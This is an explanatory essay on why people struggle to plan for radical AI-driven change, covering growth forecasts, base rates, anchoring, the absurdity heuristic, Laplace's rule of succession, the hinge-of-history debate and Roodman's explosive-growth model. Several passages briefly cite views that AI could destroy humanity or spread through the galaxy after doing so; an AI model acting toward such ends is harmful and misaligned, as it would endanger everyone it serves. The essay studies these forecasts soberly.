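# Why radical technological change is hard to take seriously in forecasting and planning

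## Two expectations about the next few decades

A person aged 35 in December 2026 who takes out a thirty-year mortgage and pays into a pension is making plans that run to about 2060. They assume that they will have a salary to pay the mortgage, that the house will keep most of its value, and that they will retire in their late sixties. The same person may also have read about advanced AI and concluded that machines will quite possibly do most human work before the mortgage ends. People who reach that conclusion usually go on planning for a world like the present one. Psychologists, economists and forecasters have studied parts of this habit, and their work bears on why people do it and how far they are right to.

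The continuity view is that the next few decades will differ from the present about as much as recent decades differed from each other. This allows for plenty of change. Someone who was 35 in 1992 had no smartphone and probably no email address, and has since got used to both while working for wages, paying off a house and retiring at roughly the usual age. Karnofsky calls this view "Business As Usual" in *This Can't Go On*.

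Governments budget on the continuity view. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, published its latest ten-year outlook in February 2026. CBO (2026) expects generative AI to speed up productivity growth, but still projects that economic growth will moderate after 2026, partly because the population is ageing. Its allowance for AI is only 0.1 percentage point of extra productivity growth up to 2036, according to a summary by the Washington think tank AEI, *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. The office also projects that growth will average 1.7% a year after inflation over the thirty years to 2056, when the mortgage in the example ends, and will have slowed to 1.5% by then, as the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Seven Key Takeaways from the Congressional Budget Office's February 25, 2026 Projection* (2026) reports. Modellers at the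 University of Pennsylvania are more pessimistic, projecting a slowdown from 2.2% to 1.1% in PWBM's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)* (2026).

The transformation view is the expectation that technology may change the basic conditions of human life within a few decades, including whether people have to work to live, how long they live, and whether humans make the important decisions. AI is the usual example today. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of such predictions, grants that some economists expect AI to transform productivity, especially if it comes to match human ability in all areas. It also gives a reason for doubt. Productivity growth in most industrial countries has slowed over several decades, perhaps because inventors have already made the easier discoveries, and AI may face the same problem.

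The two views are compatible, because the transformation view is only that transformation may happen. The 35-year-old can think continuity is more likely and still consider transformation a serious possibility. This leaves open how likely each is and what to do about it.

### What would count as radical change

Without a threshold, almost any future could be described as either a transformation or more of the same. The rate of economic growth can serve as a measurable threshold. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as world output growing by 30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

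That number is hard to judge without a feel for constant percentage growth. A pension pot of £10,000 that grows by 4% a year gains £400 in the first year and £416 in the second, because the second year's 4% applies to a larger sum. After 34 years the pot holds about £37,900. If it had grown by a flat £400 every year, it would hold only £23,600. The doubling time is how long such a quantity takes to double. For a growth rate g, written as a decimal, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g). For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years.

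*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several published expectations for world economic growth. The historical trend is 2.07% a year. A modest boost from AI, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, raises that to 2.19%. In the paper's "intelligence explosion" scenario, which follows the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, growth reaches 30% in 2028.

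Some growth rates between those extremes would still astonish finance ministry officials. In October 2026 the budget office's director, Phillip Swagel, roughly estimated that the US economy would have to grow 5% to 6% a year after inflation, more than double the latest figure, to hold the country's debt steady relative to the economy. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, reports that Swagel did not expect growth alone to achieve this, even though the office's next forecasts, due early in 2027, will include its views on AI and show stronger growth. The last two columns below are calculated from the first.

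| Growth a year | What the rate describes | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | US average to 2056 (Peter G. Peterson Foundation) | 41 years | 1.18 times |
| 2.07% | World trend (*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*) | 34 years | 1.23 times |
| 2.19% | World trend with a modest AI boost (same source) | 32 years | 1.24 times |
| 5.5% | Middle of Swagel's range for steady US debt (Ma) | 13 years | 1.71 times |
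| 30% | Explosive growth (Davidson) | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

The modest boost would leave the world economy about 1% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be, which few people would notice in their own lives. Explosive growth would be obvious to most people. Davidson illustrates it with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. He argues that AI could cause such growth only if it replaced people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories.

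Growth is only one measure, and some radical changes would not show up in it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mainly expects growth of about 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe kills everyone. Economists could not predict that catastrophe from output figures. High growth also does not mean that people are better off, and Davidson notes that explosive growth would not necessarily be good.

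### Feeling, weighing and planning

Three difficulties meet in the 35-year-old's situation, and people often run them together.

One difficulty is psychological, in that the transformation view does not feel real. A person can follow the argument, find no flaw in it, and then go back to everyday concerns. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that things feel more real when people encounter them directly.

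The epistemic difficulty is deciding how much weight each view deserves. Feelings do not settle this, because people can be right or badly wrong about AI's prospects whether they feel nothing about it or lie awake over it. Being unable to picture a future is a fact about a person's imagination, and it is evidence about 2060 only if there is a further argument that what people can't picture tends not to happen.

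Even with a perfect answer to that question, one life, or one budget, would still have to serve both views. The 35-year-old has to choose a single monthly pension contribution before finding out which future arrives. Some people plan on one view alone. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote that saving for the distant future is "pointless" given the abundance he expects from AI. Seven financial and technology specialists advised workers to keep saving, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026). Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, has stopped paying into his retirement account for the opposite reason. He puts the odds that AI ends humanity above 50%, according to Esposito's *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* (2026).

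Neither man's reasoning covers all the ways the world might be transformed. Machines could take over most work while their owners kept most of the proceeds, and workers who lost their wages would then need savings more than they do now. Varghese (2026), in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, argues that cheaper services help ordinary households, but that changes in their pay and biggest bills matter more. So someone who expects a transformation can't decide from that alone whether to save more or less.

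### Putting weights on the two views

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Decision theorists tie it to betting, as Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, their 1974 paper in the journal *Science*, explain: a person's probability for an event is defined by the bets on it that the person would accept. If the 35-year-old's credence that AI will do most human work by 2060 is 30%, then £30 is about the most this person should pay for a ticket worth £100 if it happens. (The example strains a little, since £100 might not mean much in such a world.)

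A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within some set of past cases, and Tversky and Kahneman showed that people easily neglect it. Their subjects read short descriptions of people from a group of 100 professionals. Some were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Without a description, they correctly put the chance that a member was an engineer at 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. Then they read about Dick, who was 30, married, able and well liked by his colleagues. Nothing in this description bears on his profession, yet subjects in both conditions now put the chance at 0.5. A detailed story about life in 2050 might similarly lead readers to give too little weight to how seldom such stories have come true.

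Much of the disagreement about AI comes from choosing different sets of past cases, or reference classes. Davidson had earlier compared human-level AI with various historical technologies and estimated a probability of about 20% that it would exist by 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra started mainly from the computing power needed to match a human brain and estimated about 80%. They used slightly different definitions, but the difference was far too small to explain a fourfold gap. The choice of period also matters. In the full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while growth in world output has accelerated greatly over 10,000. The continuity view will seem natural to someone who uses the shorter record as the reference class, but perhaps not to someone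 who uses the longer one.

Davidson thinks explosive growth this century is at least 10% likely. To get this figure, he multiplies a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. He also gives at least a 25% chance that growth slows until the world economy doubles only about every 50 years. These are judgements from 2021, and other people would use different numbers in the same calculation.

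When many people give such numbers, the summary can differ depending on whether one uses the median, which is the middle answer, or the mean, which is the total divided by the number of answers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked experts to suppose that machines could already do most human jobs as well as people. The experts then estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years. The median answer was 10%, but the mean was 19% because a minority gave high figures. When the question was how likely this was within thirty years, the mean was lower than the median, at 62% compared with 75%.

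The same gap can appear within a single person's forecast. Suppose the 35-year-old assigns a 90% probability to the economy growing 2% a year over a decade and a 10% probability to it growing 30% a year. The median forecast is an economy 1.2 times its starting size. The mean is about 2.5 times, which corresponds to growth of between 9% and 10% a year. A planner who uses only the median leaves out the transformation, and one who uses only the mean prepares for a growth rate that is in neither scenario.

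### Anchoring, and how far it explains the habit

One popular explanation of why people stay with the continuity view borrows the term "anchoring" from the same 1974 paper. Tversky and Kahneman used it to describe how people start from an initial value and adjust too little. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. Subjects said whether a quantity, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. Those who started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who started from 65 gave 45%. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

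People can also produce the starting value themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward, but by far too little.

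Some people who expect an ordinary 2060 may be anchoring on ordinary experience, but this extends the finding by analogy. The subjects in the wheel-of-fortune experiment were estimating a fixed fact about the present, not forecasting decades ahead. More importantly, the number on the wheel had nothing to do with Africa or the United Nations, so any influence it had on their answers was an error. Experience of the last thirty-five years, however, is evidence about the next thirty-five, and a person who starts from it errs only by adjusting too little when other evidence comes in. The two views disagree about how much adjustment is enough.

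Anchoring can also lead people to overestimate the chance of radical change. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble after each draw. Most people preferred this bet, which had a 0.48 chance of winning, to a single draw with a 0.50 chance, apparently because they started from the 90% and adjusted down too little. Arguments for transformation often depend on a similar series of events, in which capable AI has to arrive, firms have to adopt it, and output has to respond. A reader who finds each step likely may well overestimate the chance that all of them will happen.

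Preferring the continuity view, then, can be reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman thought the rules of thumb they studied were generally quite useful, and a century and a half of steady growth in the richest countries supports "expect more of the same". The 35-year-old who pays the mortgage and keeps up the pension may be acting sensibly given a 30% credence in transformation. It would be a mistake to hold that credence but plan as though it were zero, or to lower it to zero only because transformation feels unreal.

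## Whether strangeness is evidence against a forecast

People who dismiss the transformation view because it sounds outlandish have some reason to, since most outlandish-sounding claims are false. If a stranger offers the 35-year-old a pension fund that pays 40% a month, the right response is to decline without reading the prospectus. It can seem right to dismiss a forecast that machines will do most human work by 2060 just as quickly.

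### The absurdity heuristic

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of judging a claim improbable because it is unlike anything familiar. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, suggests that it mirrors judging something likely because it fits a type, with a worse fit making a claim seem less likely. He also suspects that people react more strongly when a plan depends on the strange claim. They would shrug at a man who reports seeing a little blue man in the street, but respond more sharply if he promised that the little blue man would bring gold in exchange for their wallets.

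Dismissing claims that sound absurd usually works, because eggs don't unscramble themselves and very few objects fall upward. LessWrong's wiki entry *Absurdity Heuristic* says the habit is normally very useful for detecting nonsense. Yudkowsky describes cases where it fails. A helium balloon rises, and anyone who can calculate its lift should trust the calculation over the feeling that things fall. In 1913 prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for telling investors that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic. People may also reject research findings that clash with a simple rule. Yudkowsky's example is the claim that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health, which sounds absurd to anyone who thinks that medicine cures.

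His remaining case matters most for long-range forecasts. The heuristic relies on familiar patterns continuing, and he argues that over fifty years they don't. The future is "unstable in its surface rules over fifty-year intervals", by which he seems to mean the regularities that people notice without knowing what lies behind them. The deeper laws stay put. To his knowledge, nothing in the twentieth century that would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. (A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists saved the law by counting mass as energy.)

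Yudkowsky goes further and claims that, over the last few centuries, people who cried "Absurd!" did worse than maximum entropy, the forecast of someone who knows nothing and spreads probability evenly over the possibilities. He gives no count of past predictions to support this. One commenter replied that things which once looked absurd and then happened are a self-selected sample, and recalled a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half were right or nearly so. Another thought there was too little research on how long different patterns last to justify such a strong claim.

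Suppose that calling a claim absurd means giving it a 1% chance, and that one in ten such claims comes true. For ten claims, someone who said 1% each time gave the actual results a probability of 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.9%. Someone who said 10% each time gave them 3.9%, and someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time gave them 0.1%. Calling the claims absurd was therefore worse than milder doubt but much better than saying "I don't know". It would do worse than "I don't know" only if more than about 15% of the supposedly absurd claims came true, and Yudkowsky does not show that so many did.

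Strangeness is evidence against a forecast to the extent that false forecasts sound strange more often than true ones do. Suppose that 90% of inaccurate descriptions of 2060 would sound absurd today, and that 60% of accurate ones would too. Someone who gave a forecast a 30% chance of being true should then lower that to about 22% on learning that it sounds absurd. These invented percentages show how someone can take strangeness into account without treating it as a refutation. If the 30% already included a discount for strangeness, lowering it again would count the same evidence twice.

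### When to dismiss a claim without studying it

Nobody has time to investigate everything. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had to defend himself after mocking Neom, a Saudi project that included a skyscraper as tall as a World Trade Center tower and as long as Ireland. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he argues that every argument eventually rests on a judgement of absurdity. For example, calculating that the building would cost ten times its budget would have meant assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. Checking their past projects would have meant assuming that they had no secret construction technology.

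Alexander thinks it is fine, in a public argument, to stop at the first claim that the other side agrees is too absurd to need refuting. This works for Neom because almost nobody in his audience believed in it. It fails on questions where people disagree. As a young man, Alexander read a book of pseudoscientific studies of extrasensory perception, looked for rebuttals, and found writers who only laughed at the idea. People now plainly disagree about forecasts of radical change from AI, so laughing at them is a weak reply.

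Alexander offers what he calls a mediocre answer for private thinking. People can record predictions and check them. If the things they give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, they are dismissing claims too early. They can re-examine a judgement when someone they trust asks them to, and occasionally check a belief they feel sure of. They can also ask why they are considering a claim. Someone who wonders for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058 can dismiss the idea. Neom needs a little more thought because a government proposed to spend $500 billion on it, and Alexander has to explain why it would do that if the idea is absurd. He blames a megalomaniac king and frightened advisers, but admits that he hates explaining away a belief by the motives of those who hold it.

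The same check gives a mixed result for AI. A company that sells AI has an obvious reason to promise a lot, which may be enough to explain its forecasts. It is harder to explain Nate Soares's forecast this way, since he has stopped saving for retirement because of it. He may still be wrong, but rejecting his forecast requires a better reason than that it sounds absurd.

### Waiting for something that has never happened

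The transformation view can also seem strange because nothing like the transformation has happened before. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession for such cases. It assumes that an event has the same unknown chance of happening every year, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. After N years without the event, the chance that it happens next year is then 1/(N+2).

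To get the chance of thirty more years without it, multiply the yearly chances:

(N+1)/(N+2) × (N+2)/(N+3) × … × (N+30)/(N+31)

Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, which leaves (N+1)/(N+31). The chance of at least one occurrence in the next thirty years is one minus this, or 30/(N+31).

The forecast now depends on when to start counting. If the event is machines taking over most human work, the 35-year-old could count from the beginnings of farming, from industrialisation, or from 1956, when AI research began as a field.

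The prior, which is the assumption made about the unknown chance before looking at the evidence, also matters. The philosopher Toby Ord prefers one named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and near 1. He explained why in a comment on William MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). The last column below applies this prior to the same cases.

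| Start of the count | Years without the event (N) | Chance in the next 30 years, Laplace | Chance in the next 30 years, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Industrialisation | 200 | 13% | 7% |
| AI research | 70 | 30% | 16% |

Changing the prior roughly halves the estimate, while changing the reference class can multiply it by up to a hundred. Two people who agree on all the mathematics can therefore arrive at 0.3% and 30%, mostly because they disagree about which years count as failed attempts.

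A year is informative only if the event could have happened in it, and nobody in 5000 BC was trying to build a thinking machine. For AI, the farming count consists mostly of years in which it could not have been built. That count suits a broader question, such as whether an upheaval from any cause will change how people live, but such upheavals have happened before. If the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution both qualify, the last 10,000 years contain two, and the chance of another in the next thirty years rises from 0.3% to about 0.9%.

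The rule also assumes a constant chance of success, so the years should be reasonably alike. If many more people work on AI now than in 1960, a recent year is a more serious attempt than an early one, and it might be better to count years of research effort than calendar years.

The 70-year count also has a defect, because the rule gives far too high a probability at the start, when it assigns a 50% chance to the first year. Someone who applied the rule in 1956, with N at zero, would have given a 97% chance that machines would do most human work by 1986. Someone who applied it again in 1986 would have given a 49% chance that this would happen by 2016.

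MacAskill raised a related problem in his exchange with Ord. If the rule applies to a broad event, it seems to apply equally to each specific version of it. For example, machines could take over most work first in America, China, India or Germany. None of these has happened, so each would get about 30% on the 70-year count. Together they would come to about 119%, although only one country can be first. Ord answered that people need a prior judgement about each event, which they can state as the period in which they would have given it an even chance of happening. The rule then only adjusts that judgement for the time that has passed. If someone in 1956 thought the event had an even chance of happening within fifty years, the formula becomes 30/(N+80), and the chance for the next thirty years is 20%. This is more reasonable than 30%, but it depends on a judgement made in 1956 that can't be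 derived from the rule.

### The prior against special times

MacAskill wrote his essay to defend a more ambitious argument from strangeness. The philosopher Derek Parfit once wrote that "We live during the hinge of history", and people who worry about AI often believe something similar. MacAskill finds it very hard to believe that our time is so influential, because there may be a great deal of history still to come. He calls a time influential if extra resources could do an unusual amount of good when spent directly rather than invested.

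MacAskill (2020) gives the fuller version in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* It starts from the self-sampling assumption, that before looking at the evidence people should treat themselves as a random pick from everyone who ever lives. Someone in the United Kingdom, for example, would start with a 1,000 in 66.4 million chance of being among the country's thousand strongest people. If humanity spreads to even a small part of the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The prior chance that someone alive today is among the million most influential people ever would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as the chance of three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would be one in a hundred million.

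A claim can have a tiny prior probability and still deserve belief. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet people who see that order are right to believe they saw it. MacAskill argues that the hinge claim is more like finding the pack in perfect order, which would lead most people to conclude that nobody had shuffled it. Someone whose reasoning leads to "this is the most important time ever" should likewise suspect the reasoning, because people see their own times most vividly and have a poor record of judging which events will matter. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, who called the chance to unify the country "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, so Li Si was right that the moment mattered, but that doesn't show it was the most important in 10,000 ages.

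Evidence can overcome a low prior if it is strong enough. The Bayes factor measures its strength as the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Going from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that barely reaches the usual significance threshold provides a factor of about 3, and that the case for a hinge consists of informal arguments. In the 2019 essay, he started from a prior of one in 100,000 and gave the evidence a factor of 100, which results in one in 1,000. His final range was 0.1% to 1%, though he said it felt "very made-up".

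Ord agreed that no evidence could overcome a prior that low, but he argued that the prior was wrong. A uniform prior treats the most influential century as equally likely to come early or late. But some decisive events, such as human extinction or one group making its values permanent, can happen only once. An early one rules out any later one, so the probability should fall over time. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that one comes in the next century. Ord preferred to count lives rather than centuries. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the estimate to about 5%, or 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior. He also objected that MacAskill's method leaves almost no chance of extinction in the coming century before anyone has examined the dangers.

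MacAskill objected that, under Laplace's rule, the very first person would have been 50% confident of being the strongest human who would ever live, even knowing that billions would follow. The rule's answer also depends on whether the count starts with the first mammals, humans or computers. He accepted that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but wanted to treat this as evidence rather than build it into the prior. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for things like strength, where one person's being strong doesn't prevent a stronger one from coming later. He did not insist on his 5% figure. His main claim was that any prior that declines over time rules out MacAskill's extreme figures. This seems right, because those figures require a firm commitment to one disputed way of setting priors.

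In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) found a different weakness. MacAskill defines the hinge claim to include an enormous future, but Parfit thought this time decisive partly because humanity might not survive it. Mogensen therefore calculates the prior without assuming a long future. Let N now stand for the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If N is known, the chance of being among the million most influential of them is 1/N. If N is unknown, the chance is the average of 1/N over all the possibilities, not 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is still small but more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

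Nearly all of that increase comes from the possibility that everyone dies soon. The increase makes it more plausible that this is an unusually dangerous time, but not that people today will determine the future of a galaxy full of descendants. So Mogensen and MacAskill are to some extent assessing different claims. Mogensen also points out that MacAskill believes people today are more influential than anyone before them, because they know more. Under the self-sampling assumption, that claim should also start with a low prior.

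MacAskill himself thinks the strongest reason to consider the present unusual is how fast the economy and technology are growing. If the economy grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth like today's must be confined to a short part of history. But that part could still last thousands of years, and he sees no strong reason to single out this century.

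This argument may not fully apply to the 35-year-old. The tiny prior counts against claims about the most influential people or time ever, so it bears on the idea, which MacAskill associates with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that the first superintelligent machine could decide everything that follows. But machines could do most human work by 2060 without this being the most influential time ever, just as factories transformed Britain without deciding everything that came after. Someone can therefore accept every step of MacAskill's argument and still give a 30% chance to machines doing most human work by 2060.

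He has since changed his view considerably. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been informally comparing forecasts that extend broad trends with forecasts based on the mechanisms behind them, and the second kind had done better on the early spread of COVID-19, on solar power and on AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because investment is taking AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. This is the kind of evidence he had earlier asked for, but it is weaker than a proper test, partly because successes are easier to remember than failures. He said that he wished he had kept score more formally, and that superforecasters do not share many of his present views.

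### Karnofsky's three views and the empty galaxy

For years, Holden Karnofsky rejected forecasts of radical change this century mainly because they seemed to put him at too special a moment. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he argues that the alternatives have the same problem.

He himself thinks advanced AI has a good chance of setting off an explosion in productivity by 2100. Soon afterwards, humans, or machines descended from human civilisation, could start to settle the galaxy, which is billions of years old and appears to be empty. People alive today would then be among the first of a vast number of people, and would live on the one planet, among hundreds of billions of star systems, that the settlers came from. He says readers will find it far more likely that he has delusions of grandeur.

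The conservative view is that all this will happen much later. AI may need many more scientific breakthroughs, so that the whole process takes 500 years, or civilisations may collapse and recover many times, so that it takes 100,000. Karnofsky draws both his own timetable and the conservative one on a chart of the galaxy's history, and they look identical. If a chart 1,000 pixels wide covers about 15 billion years, each pixel stands for 15 million years. A delay of 100,000 years is less than a hundredth of a pixel, so the conservative view also implies that we live at the very start of something enormous.

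According to the skeptical view, humanity will never spread through the galaxy. Settling other planets may be impossible, nobody may want to do it, or humanity may destroy itself first. Karnofsky adds that if AI destroyed humanity, the AI might spread through the galaxy instead. He gives these and other possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, but says he would feel very strange calling them overwhelmingly likely, because that would take great confidence about the limits of technology or the choices of people far in the future.

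Humanity's position is remarkable because expanding through the galaxy looks feasible and nobody seems to have done it. If other civilisations had already settled most planets, humans would be nothing special, and if space travel and computers looked impossible, they would have no reason to expect much. Scientists have long puzzled over the absence of visible aliens, which they call the Fermi paradox. Karnofsky thinks the best current analysis favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare. In that case, the hardest steps towards a settled galaxy may be ones humans have already taken. He says that finding signs of intelligent life elsewhere would move him a long way from his view, since whatever stopped those aliens from spreading would probably stop humans too.

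The title of Karnofsky's "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild" claims a little too much. He says that many of the skeptical possibilities are wild in their own way, and some surely are, such as aliens who hide from us. But it is not very wild to suppose that settling other stars will always cost more than anyone wants to pay. His stronger argument is that nobody can be nearly certain it will.

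The argument is also much weaker on dates, because it depends on a timescale of billions of years, while people plan mortgages and pensions over decades. If a conservative expects the decisive change at some point in the next 100,000 years, with every year equally likely, the chance that it comes in the next thirty is 0.03%. For this person the galaxy's future is as astonishing as it is for Karnofsky, but the pension plan doesn't need to change. With a 500-year timetable the chance is 6%, which is high enough to think about, but an ordinary 2060 is still much more likely. Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view is less urgent for the present generation. Similarly, MacAskill thought in 2020 that the most influential people might well live within the next few thousand years, but he was unwilling to pick out his own century.

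So the empty galaxy is a good answer to someone who rejects the transformation view because they think nobody could be living at so special a time. But it does not answer someone who expects an ordinary 2060 because the last few decades were ordinary. Persuading that person would take evidence about how quickly technology and the economy can change.

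## What the long record of growth and technology shows

Someone who expects an ordinary 2060 because the last few decades were ordinary is relying on a short stretch of history. In "This Can't Go On", Karnofsky draws two charts of the world economy from the same figures to show how much depends on where the stretch begins. The first chart starts in 1950 and uses a scale on which steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. The line is nearly straight, so it seems natural to extend it. The second chart starts in 5000 BC. Its jagged line gets steeper until it is close to vertical, and everything since 1950 fits into a sliver at the right-hand edge.

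In *The end of economic growth*, the economist Robert Gordon (2016) cites an estimate by the historian Angus Maddison that growth in the western world averaged 0.06% a year from AD 1 to 1820. At that rate, an economy would take about 35 years to grow by 2%.

### Why growth at today's rate has to end

If the world economy grew by 2% a year, it would double every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have doubled 234 times and reached about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Karnofsky calculates that the galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, by dividing a high estimate of its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. Each atom would then have to support at least three economies the size of today's world economy. Nobody could leave the galaxy in that time to find more atoms without travelling faster than light.

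The exact number of atoms hardly matters, because at 2% growth a year, a galaxy with ten times as many would allow only another 116 years of growth. Energy would run out sooner. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or about tenfold every century. At that rate, people would have to cover all the Earth's land with solar panels within 350 years and capture the sun's whole output within 1,350 years.

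One objection is that economic output measures value, and a better novel needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky grants that some technology might support several of today's civilisations on each atom. But this would require a far more radical change in how people live than any in history, so it would hardly count as more of the same.

MacAskill made a similar calculation, and the same caution applies to it. Growth of a few percent a year is temporary, but it could continue until the 35-year-old retires, and for thousands of years afterwards, without reaching Karnofsky's limit. If it were equally likely to stop at any point in the 8,200 years, the chance of it stopping in the next thirty would be about 0.4%.

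The arithmetic also doesn't show how growth will end. It could fade away, or a catastrophe could cut it short. It could also speed up first and reach the limits much earlier, after about 250 years if the economy doubled every year, or about 20 if it doubled every month. Karnofsky doubts that growth will simply fade, because the long chart shows it accelerating. His claim is separate from the arithmetic and depends on what kind of curve the history follows.

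### A curve that reaches infinity

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a curve to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BC to 2019. In 1990 dollars, the earliest estimate is $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400, and the latest is $73.6 trillion.

He later summarised the growth rule in a reply to a critic:

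g = s × yᴮ

Here g is the growth rate, y is output, s is a constant, and B determines how much growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant percentage rate, like the pension pot that earns 4% a year. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55.

With that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the rule held exactly from there, the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that 9, and the one after that 6. These periods shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only about 41 years, so output would become infinite by about 2060, around when the 35-year-old hopes to retire.

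Roodman's own fit reaches infinite output sooner, because it uses the whole 12,000 years and recent growth has been slower than the long pattern implies. He added random shocks, to allow for events like the Black Death, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Starting from 2019, the median year for infinite output is 2047, and the 95% range extends 16 years either side. The probability that the economy does not explode is one in 10⁶⁹. Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043. All these probabilities assume that the equation has the right form, which is the main thing in doubt.

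The curve has a basis in economic theory. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, just as building a second copy of the economy would. Doubling the technology doubles output again, because everyone can use a new idea at once. Output is now 4, which leaves four times as much to invest. Each input then rises from 2 to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36. One more round would bring it to 1,764. The economist Robert Solow's standard model doesn't produce this runaway growth, because in it technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society spends on research.

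Curves like this have given wrong forecasts before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman does not expect infinite output either. He thinks the infinity shows that the model stops being accurate beyond some point. For example, in its equations, inventions spread around the world instantly. With realistic delays, output would become very large but not infinite. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and that output might someday spike or plunge. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, most plausibly through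 AI.

### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Roodman tested the model against history by fitting it to the data up to one date and checking where the next figure ranked among the model's simulations. If the model were right, these ranks should be spread evenly from low to high. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations that started from 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. The four figures since 1990 were all surprisingly low. Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, takes this as a strong sign that the model does not describe actual history and that its fit is getting worse. Roodman accepts that the nineteenth century seems to have broken with the past.

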